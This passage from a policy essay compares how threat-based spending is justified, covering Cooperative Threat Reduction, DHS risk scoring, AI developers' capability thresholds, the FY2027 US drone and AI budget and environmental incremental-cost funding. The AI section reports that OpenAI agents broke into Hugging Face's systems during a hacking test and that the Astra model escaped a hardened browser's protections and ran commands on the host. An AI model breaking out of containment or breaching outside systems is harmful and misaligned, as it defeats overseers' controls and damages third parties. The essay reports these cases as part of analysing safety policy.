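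The tally was weaker evidence of how much safer people were. "Deactivated" meant that a warhead had come off its missile or bomber, not that technicians had taken it apart, and Russia kept American inspectors away from the dismantling itself. It is also uncertain how much of the reduction American money caused, because arms control treaties already obliged Russia to retire many of the missiles and some were close to the end of their service lives. The money probably did make the work faster and more secure. A count of destroyed missiles also doesn't measure the chance that someone would steal nuclear material from a poorly guarded store, which was the danger many supporters feared most.

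As the programme succeeded, it began to run out of missiles to destroy, so this way of counting became less useful. The US National Research Council's *Global Security Engagement* (2009) recommended continuing the traditional work and adding new activities and partners beyond the former Soviet Union. Much of the expanded programme would consist of training, disease surveillance and cooperation between scientists. The report argued that the resulting professional relationships contribute directly to national security and that the government needed new metrics to reflect that contribution.

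Such metrics are hard to devise. If a border post with new radiation detectors finds no smuggled uranium, it may be deterring smugglers or missing them. The Defense Department drew up a set of measures, which a second committee assessed in the National Academies' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012). That report also discusses the limits of metrics and how one might measure trust. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat* (2013), a review of the programme's first twenty years, noted that members of Congress were still asking about the metrics. The work that replaced missile destruction may have been just as valuable per dollar, but its supporters had to argue for that without a figure comparable to the number of missiles destroyed.

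### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

After 2001 Congress also paid states and cities to prepare for terrorism. It would have made little sense to wait for a certified plot against each city, so the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) scored places by their risk, using a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. A city with a 2% yearly chance of an attempt, a 50% chance that it succeeds and a likely loss of $1bn has an expected loss of $10m a year.

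DHS did not have good numbers to put into the formula. GAO found in 2008 that the department had given every state and urban area the same vulnerability score, 1.0, so vulnerability had no effect on who received the money. Congress had also guaranteed each state a minimum share, no matter how low its risk.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the general framework. But except for natural disasters, it found no DHS methods "yet adequate for supporting DHS decision making", because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable. It did not accept the scarcity of past attacks as an excuse, and recommended expert judgment, game theory and Bayesian statistics. It considered careful estimates worth making if the department documented them and stated their uncertainty.

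The exception for natural disasters points to a deeper problem with multiplying the three terms, which is that a terrorist, unlike a hurricane, can choose the least protected town. Suppose a second city has half the first city's threat but is otherwise identical, so its expected loss is $5m and the combined expected loss is $15m. If a grant cuts the first city's vulnerability from 50% to 10% and the threat stays fixed, the formula gives a combined loss of $7m. But if everyone who would have attacked the first city attacks the second instead, the threat there rises to 3% and the combined loss is still $15m. The committee defined risk more loosely, as a function of the three terms. Its advice to DHS included building up expertise in social science, the field that would have to supply evidence about how attackers respond.

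John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, found a way to test the spending without estimating the threat at all. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they took the increase in yearly US homeland security spending since 2001, about $75bn, and worked out how many attacks there would have to be for it to break even:

attacks per year = extra spending ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk that the spending removes)

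They assumed that the measures in place before 2001 already removed half the risk and that the extra spending removed another 45%, a deliberately generous assumption. Their best-known result is for a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, with an assumed loss of $100m. The extra spending would be justified only if terrorists attempted 1,667 such attacks a year, more than four a day, because the extra measures would then stop 750 of them and save $75bn.

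The answer changes greatly with the size of the attack. With round figures for the loss, the formula gives:

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100m (a large car bomb) | 1,667 a year |
| $5bn (bombs on a city's trains) | 33 a year |
| $200bn (the scale of September 2001) | 5 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear explosion in a city) | 1 every 30 years |

Someone who thinks car bombs are the main danger will find the spending absurd, while someone who thinks nuclear terrorism has a 3% chance of happening each year, and that these measures would remove 45% of that risk, can defend all of it. The calculation gives both sides a definite number to argue about, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

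The 45% is an assumption, much like Jones's figure for the effectiveness of safety spending. The $75bn is a total that may include both good and bad purchases. In earlier work on aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and air marshals about $180m. If a life is valued at $10m, a government should buy the doors but not the marshals, although both respond to the same named threat.

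### Capability thresholds in AI

AI developers have written a related rule into their own safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is committed to paying for the safeguards, whatever they cost, or holding the model back, which may cost far more. BioShield's certificate, by contrast, unlocked a reserve of money.

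OpenAI has reached Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a then unreleased model. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model that designation. By then Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it had also found and used two others that nobody had reported.

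On 7 August, without waiting for the firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. BioShield required an official to establish the threat before any money was released, whereas OpenAI treated being unable to rule out the threat as sufficient reason to act. OpenAI's rule is probably better for a danger that can grow within weeks.

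Monitoring is the only safeguard whose cost OpenAI has published. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, so a model run that costs $100 would cost about $20 more. The figure varies widely between tasks, and OpenAI gave no total in dollars. OpenAI justified the extra spending by pointing to a named threat.

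OpenAI also withheld things, but the threshold explains only some of them. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, when it judged that new safety and security requirements were in place. The formal designation came four days after that run resumed.

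At release, OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. A Critical rating therefore does not keep a model off the market. On 5 November, OpenAI released a second Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers for authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

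OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards work resembles the warhead tally. In a set of requests meant to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement against known tricks, but how much it lowers the chance of a serious attack depends on what attackers try next and how many attempts they get.

### What Anthropic dropped

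Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company removed that general commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

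Anthropic now promises to delay its models in only two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, the policy requires no delay. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which leaves any other delay to its judgment at the time.

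Anthropic's reasons for the change apply to threat certification in general. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain findings to persuade governments or other companies to act.

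Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards by itself, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". VaxGen's contract had failed in much the same way, with a recognised threat and no working product. HHS kept its money, but the country remained exposed. An AI developer whose safeguard fails can still remove the exposure by stopping work on the model, as Anthropic's old policy had required.

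Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone might make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. That could be true, but any competitor could say the same, and if they all did, no developer would ever stop at a threshold. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regarded the revision as a broken commitment, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The second conclusion goes too far, because while the safeguards were affordable, the earlier policy did push Anthropic to develop filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025.

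### Whether a developer can certify its own threat

Under BioShield, one department certified the threat, another chose the product, and a company sold it. An AI developer itself builds and tests the model, decides whether it has crossed the threshold, chooses the safeguards, judges whether they are good enough, and collects the revenue. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" by an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

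Developers know their models better than anyone else, and OpenAI's designation of Astra shows that a developer will sometimes certify a threat even when doing so hurts its business. But one case doesn't show how often developers would decline to certify a threat when the evidence was ambiguous and a rival was about to release. A developer loses time and sales by finding a threat, although a Critical rating may also help it sell a security product to some customers. Government departments have the opposite incentive, since defence planners may exaggerate a threat that brings them money.

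Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The team has six people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

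OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. It chose four organisations in November, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offered them access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things. But researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell well short of the access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September. None of the four can read the company's internal messages, and one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

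These evaluators can expose a bad certification, which is valuable, but they cannot replace the certifying authority because the companies choose them and still decide whether to train or release a model. A developer can also rewrite the threshold, even though it has a commercial interest in the result. Congress rewrote BioShield too, but it did so by public vote and without such an interest.

Both companies accept the need for something stronger. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies prove their safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify who would enforce this. They would base the limits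 partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code and outsiders cannot check them, so an authority that relied on them would still have to trust the developer about when a model had reached the limit.

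## Military AI spending: planning for a named rival or for general capability

A defence ministry may stand to gain money by reporting a threat, and it usually knows more about the danger than the legislators who vote on its budget.

Defence planners have two established ways of basing budgets on threats. Threat-based planning sizes the armed forces to fight a specified enemy in a specified war. Capabilities-based planning sizes them to handle a range of possible dangers, including some that no known enemy poses yet. "Capability" here means what forces can do, such as shooting down drones at night, not what an AI model can do.

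### How each method produces a number

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, has written a guide to capabilities-based planning for foreign defence ministries. The guide, *Defense Governance and Management* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019), begins by comparing this approach with threat-based planning, in which planners pick one or a few scenarios and work out how large a force would win at an acceptable risk. Threat-based planning suits a country whose dangers are easy to recognise, and it assumes that a force able to handle the main threat can also handle lesser ones.

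A capabilities-based planner doubts that assumption and tests the force against many more scenarios. No country can afford to prepare fully for all of them, so the planner looks for a mix of forces that fits the budget and would perform acceptably in most of them.

Suppose a country expects its neighbour to attack its main air base with 600 drones (the numbers are invented). It needs two interceptors for each drone, or 1,200, and it has 400. A threat-based planner would ask for 800 more at $50,000 each, or $40m. A capabilities-based planner would also consider attacks on a smaller base and attacks by cruise missiles, which these interceptors cannot stop. This planner might spend $20m of the same $40m on 400 interceptors and the rest on mobile launchers and a few better missiles. The country would then be less ready for the attack it expects but better protected against the others.

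The threat-based request is easy to audit, but it depends heavily on the estimate of the enemy's force. If intelligence officers estimate that the neighbour has 1,200 drones instead of 600, the country needs 2,400 interceptors, 2,000 more than it has, and the request rises from $40m to $100m. A capabilities-based budget doesn't depend that much on any single estimate, but its weakness is that planners can always think of another scenario.

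### Rumsfeld, Gates and Hoffman

American planning was based on threats for forty years, first from the Soviet Union and then from regional powers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). *Bad Idea*, a 2017 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that planners in the late 1990s commonly used two scenarios, a North Korean invasion of the South and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Congress set up a commission to review defence planning in 1997, and the commission worried that this two-war standard had become "a means of justifying the current force structure", which would mean planners were choosing the threat to fit the existing budget.

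In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, shifted planning from who an adversary might be to how it might fight, for example with anti-satellite weapons or cyber attacks. Critics replied that this favoured expensive equipment, such as the F-22 fighter, for imagined wars while soldiers were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. General James Mattis suspected that it also weakened public support, since voters may not pay for a capability when nobody can tell them which adversary it is meant to counter.

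By 2009 his successor, Robert Gates, had returned to focusing on what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers to the Army, and the Air Force moved money from fighters towards drones and simpler aircraft.

An Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial argued that Gates had gone too far, and listed five events that planners had missed: the Gulf War of 1991, Kosovo, the attacks of September 2001, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. The list is weaker evidence against threat-based planning than it looks, because the last two happened after Rumsfeld had switched methods. The magazine also belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, which stood to lose fighters. Still, its opening example is a good one. Nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's 1989 Senate confirmation hearing for defence secretary,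 but US forces under him later used stealth aircraft against Iraq. Harold Brown's Pentagon had begun developing those aircraft in the 1970s without such a war in mind.

Frank Hoffman, a retired Pentagon official, proposed a third approach shortly before the latest national strategy. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, would have planners start from missions and rank them:

1. Defend the homeland.
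2. Deter aggression in Asia.
3. Modernise the nuclear deterrent.
4. Conduct unconventional warfare, including counterterrorism.
5. Deter aggression in Europe.
6. Improve security in space.

Hoffman mainly argues against the demand, still popular in Washington, for a force that can win two big wars at once. Congress has never fully funded such a force, and he expects that trying to build one would produce an army with perhaps 70% of the people and 70% of the modern equipment it needed. With a ranked list, Congress can at least see which mission a payment serves and what to cut first, but the size of the payment still depends on how much risk the country accepts in each mission.

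CSIS calls most of this argument a false debate. It argues that both methods start from threats and differ only in how many they examine, so planners should instead debate how to divide money between gaps they can see now and needs that may appear later. Taliaferro and colleagues agree that capabilities-based planning still considers threats, which seems logically right.

The choice between planning for a named rival and planning for general capability affects budgets. Narrowing the range of dangers in 2009 changed what the Pentagon bought, and the services that gained or lost by it considered the dispute substantive. The choice also affects how easily an outsider can check a request. A legislator can check whether North Korea still has the forces described in a scenario, but can check little in a reference to future dangers. Both methods require planners to write down scenarios and test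 the force against them, so a budget request that only mentions a dangerous world does not meet the requirements of either.

### The request for fiscal 2027

For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked for $1.45tn for the Defense Department, which it calls the Department of War. That is 44% more than the year before, according to the department's *Overview* (2026). About $1.1tn would come from annual appropriations. The other $350bn would be one-off "mandatory" money, which Republicans could pass with a simple majority in the Senate through reconciliation.

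President Trump announced the total before the Department of War published its case for it. On 7 January 2026 he said that the military budget should be $1.5tn instead of $1tn because of "these very troubled and dangerous times". The department's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides from the spring, repeats his statement and attributes the increase to a "complex and increasingly dangerous threat environment". The department also promises hundreds of thousands of jobs, but job numbers don't measure defence. The slides contain no calculation that shows why any danger requires $1.5tn. The early announcement doesn't prove that officials fitted the contents to the number, though, because they work on a budget for months.

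The largest increase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office set up in 2025 to speed up the development of drones and other unmanned systems. It received $225.9m in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for up to $54.6bn for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

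The request covers more than DAWG's earlier budget of $225.9m did. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance. Some of the money would therefore have gone to drones anyway under other headings, so $225.9m is far below the true baseline. The request also covers several years. If the department spread the money evenly over five, it would spend about $11bn a year, still nearly fifty times DAWG's earlier budget.

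The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6bn of the drone money into five parts:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned vehicles and signalling demand to industry | $16.9bn |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4bn |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | $13.5bn |
| Software and control systems that let machines work together | $4.5bn |
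| Training people and running exercises | $4.3bn |

Only the software line, about a twelfth of the total, is clearly AI spending, although many of the vehicles would carry AI too. The breakdown makes sense as capabilities-based planning, since a drone is of little use without trained operators, spare parts and a way to reach the front. One part has a rough physical target of extending protection against drones to more than 250 sites.

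The department justifies the spending by pointing to what other armies have done with drones. It cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts", and an official told DefenseScoop (2026) that American forces needed Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. This is fairly good evidence that drones matter in war, but it doesn't show whether $20bn or $80bn would be a better sum.

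The Pentagon announced DAWG's predecessor, the Replicator programme, in 2023 as an answer to China, but the programme had no permanent place in the department and no steady funding. It had stalled by 2025, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year and moved its work into DAWG, according to Defense One (2026).

**AI and command systems.** The Department of War asked for another $58.5bn for AI and for joint command and control, a plan to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services. Nearly four fifths, $46bn, would build what it calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal", meaning data centres and other computing that the government mostly owns. The rest includes $6.8bn for fitting AI tools into existing systems, $2.3bn for two battlefield networks and $2.2bn for research.

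The department gives two reasons for the $46bn. The first is to build "enduring strategic advantage", which is a claim about rivals. The second is that its offices now buy graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) separately and haphazardly, which it calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". A single shared system would cut duplication and increase the government's bargaining power.

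The second reason could have supported an incremental-cost justification. The infrastructure line had no earlier funding, so its budget base is zero, but its baseline is what those offices would otherwise have spent on their scattered chips. If that were $4bn a year for five years, the incremental cost of the new system would be $26bn, not $46bn. If it were $1bn a year, it would be $41bn. The request gives neither the present cost nor the expected saving, so Congress could not tell which figure was closer.

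**Munitions.** The same document justifies missile spending differently. Its request includes $19.6bn for "the current incremental costs" of speeding up production of twelve munitions, and it itemises most of the remaining $27bn by weapon. For instance, the Army would pay $6.1bn for 1,429 Patriot interceptors, about $4.3m each, to increase the production rate. Another $4.8bn would buy 373 interceptors for a longer-range system, partly to replace those that American forces had fired in the past year.

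A legislator can dispute these figures by asking why the Army needs 1,429 rather than 1,000, or whether $4.3m is a fair price, but can't ask such questions about an enduring advantage. The $19.6bn is harder to dispute because the Department of War doesn't divide it between the twelve weapons or say what production would have been without it.

The missile spending is also tied to an unusually specific threat. In a series of war games about Taiwan that Hoffman cites, the United States would probably have used up its most important precision munitions in less than a week. The scenario, rate of use, existing stock and price per missile together come close to the air-base calculation, while the AI budget lines have nothing comparable.

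### What Congress had done by December 2026

Two months into the fiscal year, Congress had passed neither the annual defence bill nor the $350bn, and the government was running on temporary funding.

House appropriators released their defence bill, worth about $1tn, in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). By August, three of the four main committees had worked through the administration's proposal (McDougall, 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). The House then passed a budget plan that left room for $60bn of one-off defence money, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, instead of $350bn (MeriTalk, 2026, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*).

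The Senate Appropriations Committee published its bill in November. It moved nearly $69bn of the one-off request into the annual budget and left out the rest:

| Item | Requested as one-off money | In the Senate committee's annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | $47.0bn | $47.2bn |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5bn | $9.4bn |
| Drones and defence against drones | $53.6bn | $6.2bn |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the committee's figures can include items from outside the one-off request. DAWG would get an additional $3bn, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. That is about a twentieth of the $54.6bn the administration requested, but thirteen times what the office had in 2026.

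The AI infrastructure probably did worse. If nearly all the committee's money for new munitions contracts came out of the one-off request, then munitions, Golden Dome and the F-35 fighter account for about $56bn of the $69bn the committee moved. Additions for drones and drone defence account for perhaps $5bn more. That leaves about $8bn for everything else, less than a fifth of the $46bn.

The committee thought the world was at least as dangerous as the administration did. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as "increasingly aligned adversaries" and recommends about $92bn more in annual money than the administration had sought. The committee objected to the administration's request for one-off funding. It argued that companies build factories when they expect orders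 every year, and that a single payment doesn't give them that expectation. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous round of one-off money almost a year after Congress passed it. House appropriators called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The committee and the administration considered the same enemies but reached budgets that differ by more than $250bn, so the list of enemies can't have determined the amount.

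The $350bn looked very unlikely to be approved. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes, so a bill relying on Republican votes alone had to pass before the new Congress sat in January. Trump insisted on 2 December that his total "cannot be cut!", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the two chambers had not agreed on overall spending, with a shutdown deadline nine days away.

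Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the one-off money the department would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. If the department means it, it thinks the next dollar does more good in drones than in those weapons. The request itself made no such claim about marginal benefit. Michael's statement also raises the question of why the department wouldn't make the same trade with a full budget.

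### The argument from competition with China

Deterring China is the second of four aims in the 2026 US defence strategy, after defending the homeland. The strategy relies on "denial", which means convincing China that an attack on Taiwan or its neighbours would fail. Justifying AI spending on this basis requires evidence of what China is doing in military AI and an explanation of how American spending would change the outcome.

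The official justification for the AI money has little detail. The AI section of the Department of War's one-off request cites the need "to stay ahead of our adversaries" but doesn't name one or give a figure for any rival's spending. The summary chapter of the department's main budget document mentions China alongside $11.7bn for forces and bases in the Pacific and $2bn for Taiwan, but not alongside the $58.5bn for AI. Some lines refer readers to classified details, so members of Congress may have seen more.

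Evidence about China's navy shows what a better case could look like. Hoffman reports that the Chinese fleet grew from 271 to 328 ships between 2012 and 2024, while the American fleet grew from 284 to 289. In 2023, Chinese yards launched 30 naval ships and American yards launched nine. Satellites can photograph ships, and ship counts are more informative than budgets because a dollar buys different amounts in each country. But the counts need interpreting, because American ships are larger and carry about twice as many missiles in total. American ships are also spread around the world, while China's are nearly all in the Pacific.

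AI is harder to count. An analyst could estimate a rival's chips, data centres and electricity, but the same data centre can serve a shopping site or an army. American companies invest enormous sums of their own money in commercial AI, but a commercial lead might or might not become a military one.

The request is even vaguer about how the spending would reduce the threat. The $46bn would make war less likely only if more computing gave American forces better tools, those tools improved their chances in a war, and Chinese leaders noticed and were deterred. The request doesn't quantify any of these steps. It could have included a break-even figure like the ones Mueller and Stewart calculated for homeland security. Suppose a war over Taiwan would cost the United States $5tn, an invented sum. The $46bn would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that war by 0.92 percentage points over the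 life of the equipment. Supporters and sceptics could then debate whether data centres can lower the risk that much.

The calculation would also have to account for China's response. Hoffman warns that a costly missile shield could start an arms race "that confers no strategic benefit" if opponents build around it. The same could happen with AI. If China matched half of the advantage the $46bn bought, the spending would have to be twice as effective to break even. If China matched all of it, both countries would have spent money without changing the balance between them.

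New weapons can create dangers of their own, and a justification based on reducing threats should subtract them. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) describes a Senate hearing on the science priorities in the Pentagon's request. The Republican senator Joni Ernst pointed to the increase for DAWG and said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than it had anticipated in its 2023 rules on human judgment. Michael agreed that the rules needed updating, partly because of what adversaries could now do. He was using the rival as a reason to change the safeguard as well as to buy the weapon. He may be right, but he could have given the same answer however small the rival's programme was.

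### The missile gap

The best-known American case of exaggerating a rival's strength began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Newspapers and senators warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

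The missile gap was in America's favour. Photographs from spy planes had shown no large Soviet deployment, and satellites began to cover far more Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now usually put the true number at about four.

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build. Public debate treated it as a forecast of what Soviet industry would build, and Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles. The military services' interests also affected the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and the Navy gave the lowest. Anyone who now infers a Chinese military AI programme from China's factories and engineers is also treating capacity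 as intention, and should have other evidence of intention.

The Kennedy administration knew within months that the missile gap was false, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. It had other reasons for building them, so the error does not explain the whole cost. The fear that a second enemy will take advantage of a war elsewhere has also been wrong before. Hoffman points out that the Soviet Union made no move in Europe while American forces were tied down in Korea and Vietnam.

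Defenders of early spending reply that weapons take years to build and an enemy may not wait. Cheney could use stealth aircraft in 1991 only because an earlier administration had paid for them without proof that anyone would need them. A country that waits until its missiles run out in a real war cannot make up the lost time. Even the missile gap is hard to dismiss as simple waste, since by about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Some would call the early American build-up foresight, and others would say it helped provoke the Soviet one.

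Whether to wait depends on how much harm a delay would do and what the country could learn in the meantime. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival has a dangerous new weapon (the numbers are again invented). A $50bn programme would avoid $500bn of losses if the weapon exists and nothing if it doesn't. Starting now is worth $50bn on average (20% of $500bn, less the $50bn cost). Now suppose that $1bn of intelligence work would reveal within a year whether the weapon exists, so that the country could start the programme only if it needed to. If starting a year late did no harm, waiting would be worth $89bn on average (20% of $450bn, less $1bn). If starting late halved the benefit to $250bn, waiting would be worth $39bn, less than starting now. The two choices are equal when about 61% of the benefit survives the delay.

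The case for buying early is strong for things that are slow to make and keep their value, such as missile factories, and for dangers that intelligence cannot clarify in time. It is weaker for AI chips, which newer models outperform within a few years. If a department bought $46bn of computing early and the threat arrived late, it would face that threat with old equipment. Buildings and power connections take longer to provide and last longer, so the department could pay for those first and order most of the chips once it knew more about what China had built and what its own forces could use.

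## Paying only the additional cost over a baseline: environmental funds

The Pentagon's request for AI computing included no baseline. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that makes grants to developing countries, spent more than a decade trying to get one for every project it supported.

Under its founding rule, the Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays only the extra cost of turning a project with national benefits into one with global benefits. A country will build a power station for its own citizens, but it has little reason to pay more for one that emits less carbon, because most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The GEF can pay the difference. The rule should also stop GEF grants from replacing aid that the country would have received anyway.

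The idea dates from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1992 rich countries accepted it in the treaties on climate and biodiversity, promising to cover developing countries' "agreed full incremental costs".

### How the calculation works

The GEF set out its method in a 1996 policy, which the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Incremental Cost Assessment* (2007) describes in detail. In outline, the people designing a project had to:

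1. Define the baseline, which is what the country would do in its own interest. It had to be technically feasible, economically attractive and financially realistic.
2. Define an alternative that gives the country the same benefits as the baseline and adds a global one, at the lowest cost.
3. Subtract the cost of the baseline from the cost of the alternative.
4. Deduct whatever else the country saves by not going ahead with the baseline.
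5. Agree on the result with the country, and on who pays for it.

Suppose a country plans to build a coal plant for $100m (the numbers are invented). A wind farm that supplies the same electricity would cost $130m to build but $10m less to run over its life, in today's money, because it needs no coal. The increment is the extra $30m for construction minus the $10m saving, or $20m. If the GEF and other donors pay that $20m, the wind farm costs the country no more than the coal plant would have.

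Only some domestic gains count in this calculation. If cleaner air also saved the country's hospitals $5m, an economist might deduct that too, since the country should be willing to pay for its own health. Under the 1996 policy, the country kept such benefits and the increment stayed at $20m. This made agreement easier because nobody had to put a price on clean air, but the GEF might pay for something the country would have paid for anyway. Later guidance omitted the deduction for savings, and some people came to believe that the GEF should not pay for anything with a local benefit.

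The increment depends heavily on the baseline. If the country says it would have built a cheaper, dirtier coal plant for $90m, the increment rises to $30m. If its own laws would have required $10m of filters on the original plant, the increment falls to $10m. If it would have built the wind farm anyway, the increment is zero. Once the wind farm is running, nobody can check the baseline directly, because the coal plant was never built.

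Countries therefore gain by describing a cheap and dirty baseline, and those that have already cleaned up may get less. The GEF's governing Council recognised the second problem in 1995 and asked the fund to apply a notion of "environmental reasonableness", so that it would not penalise countries for making progress. The GEF never defined the term and later stopped discussing it.

Even an accurate increment doesn't show whether a project is worth funding. The wind farm's $20m increment would buy reductions at $5 a tonne if the project prevented four million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but at $50 a tonne if it prevented only 400,000. The 1996 policy did not require anyone to put a money value on global benefits, and the GEF never meant to use the calculation to rank projects by their return.

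### What the GEF's own evaluators found

The GEF's evaluators presented their findings on the rule in December 2006 and published the full report the following May. They checked 140 projects from 2005 for compliance with the reporting requirements, and specialists graded the technical quality of 86. They also interviewed 55 people who worked on projects and received survey responses from 159 people, 119 of whom completed the survey. The survey sample was not representative, and the interviews included too few officials from recipient countries.

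Each project document had to cover six elements:

| Required element | Projects that included it | Graded strong or adequate |
|---|---|---|
| National goals and baseline | 75% | 63% |
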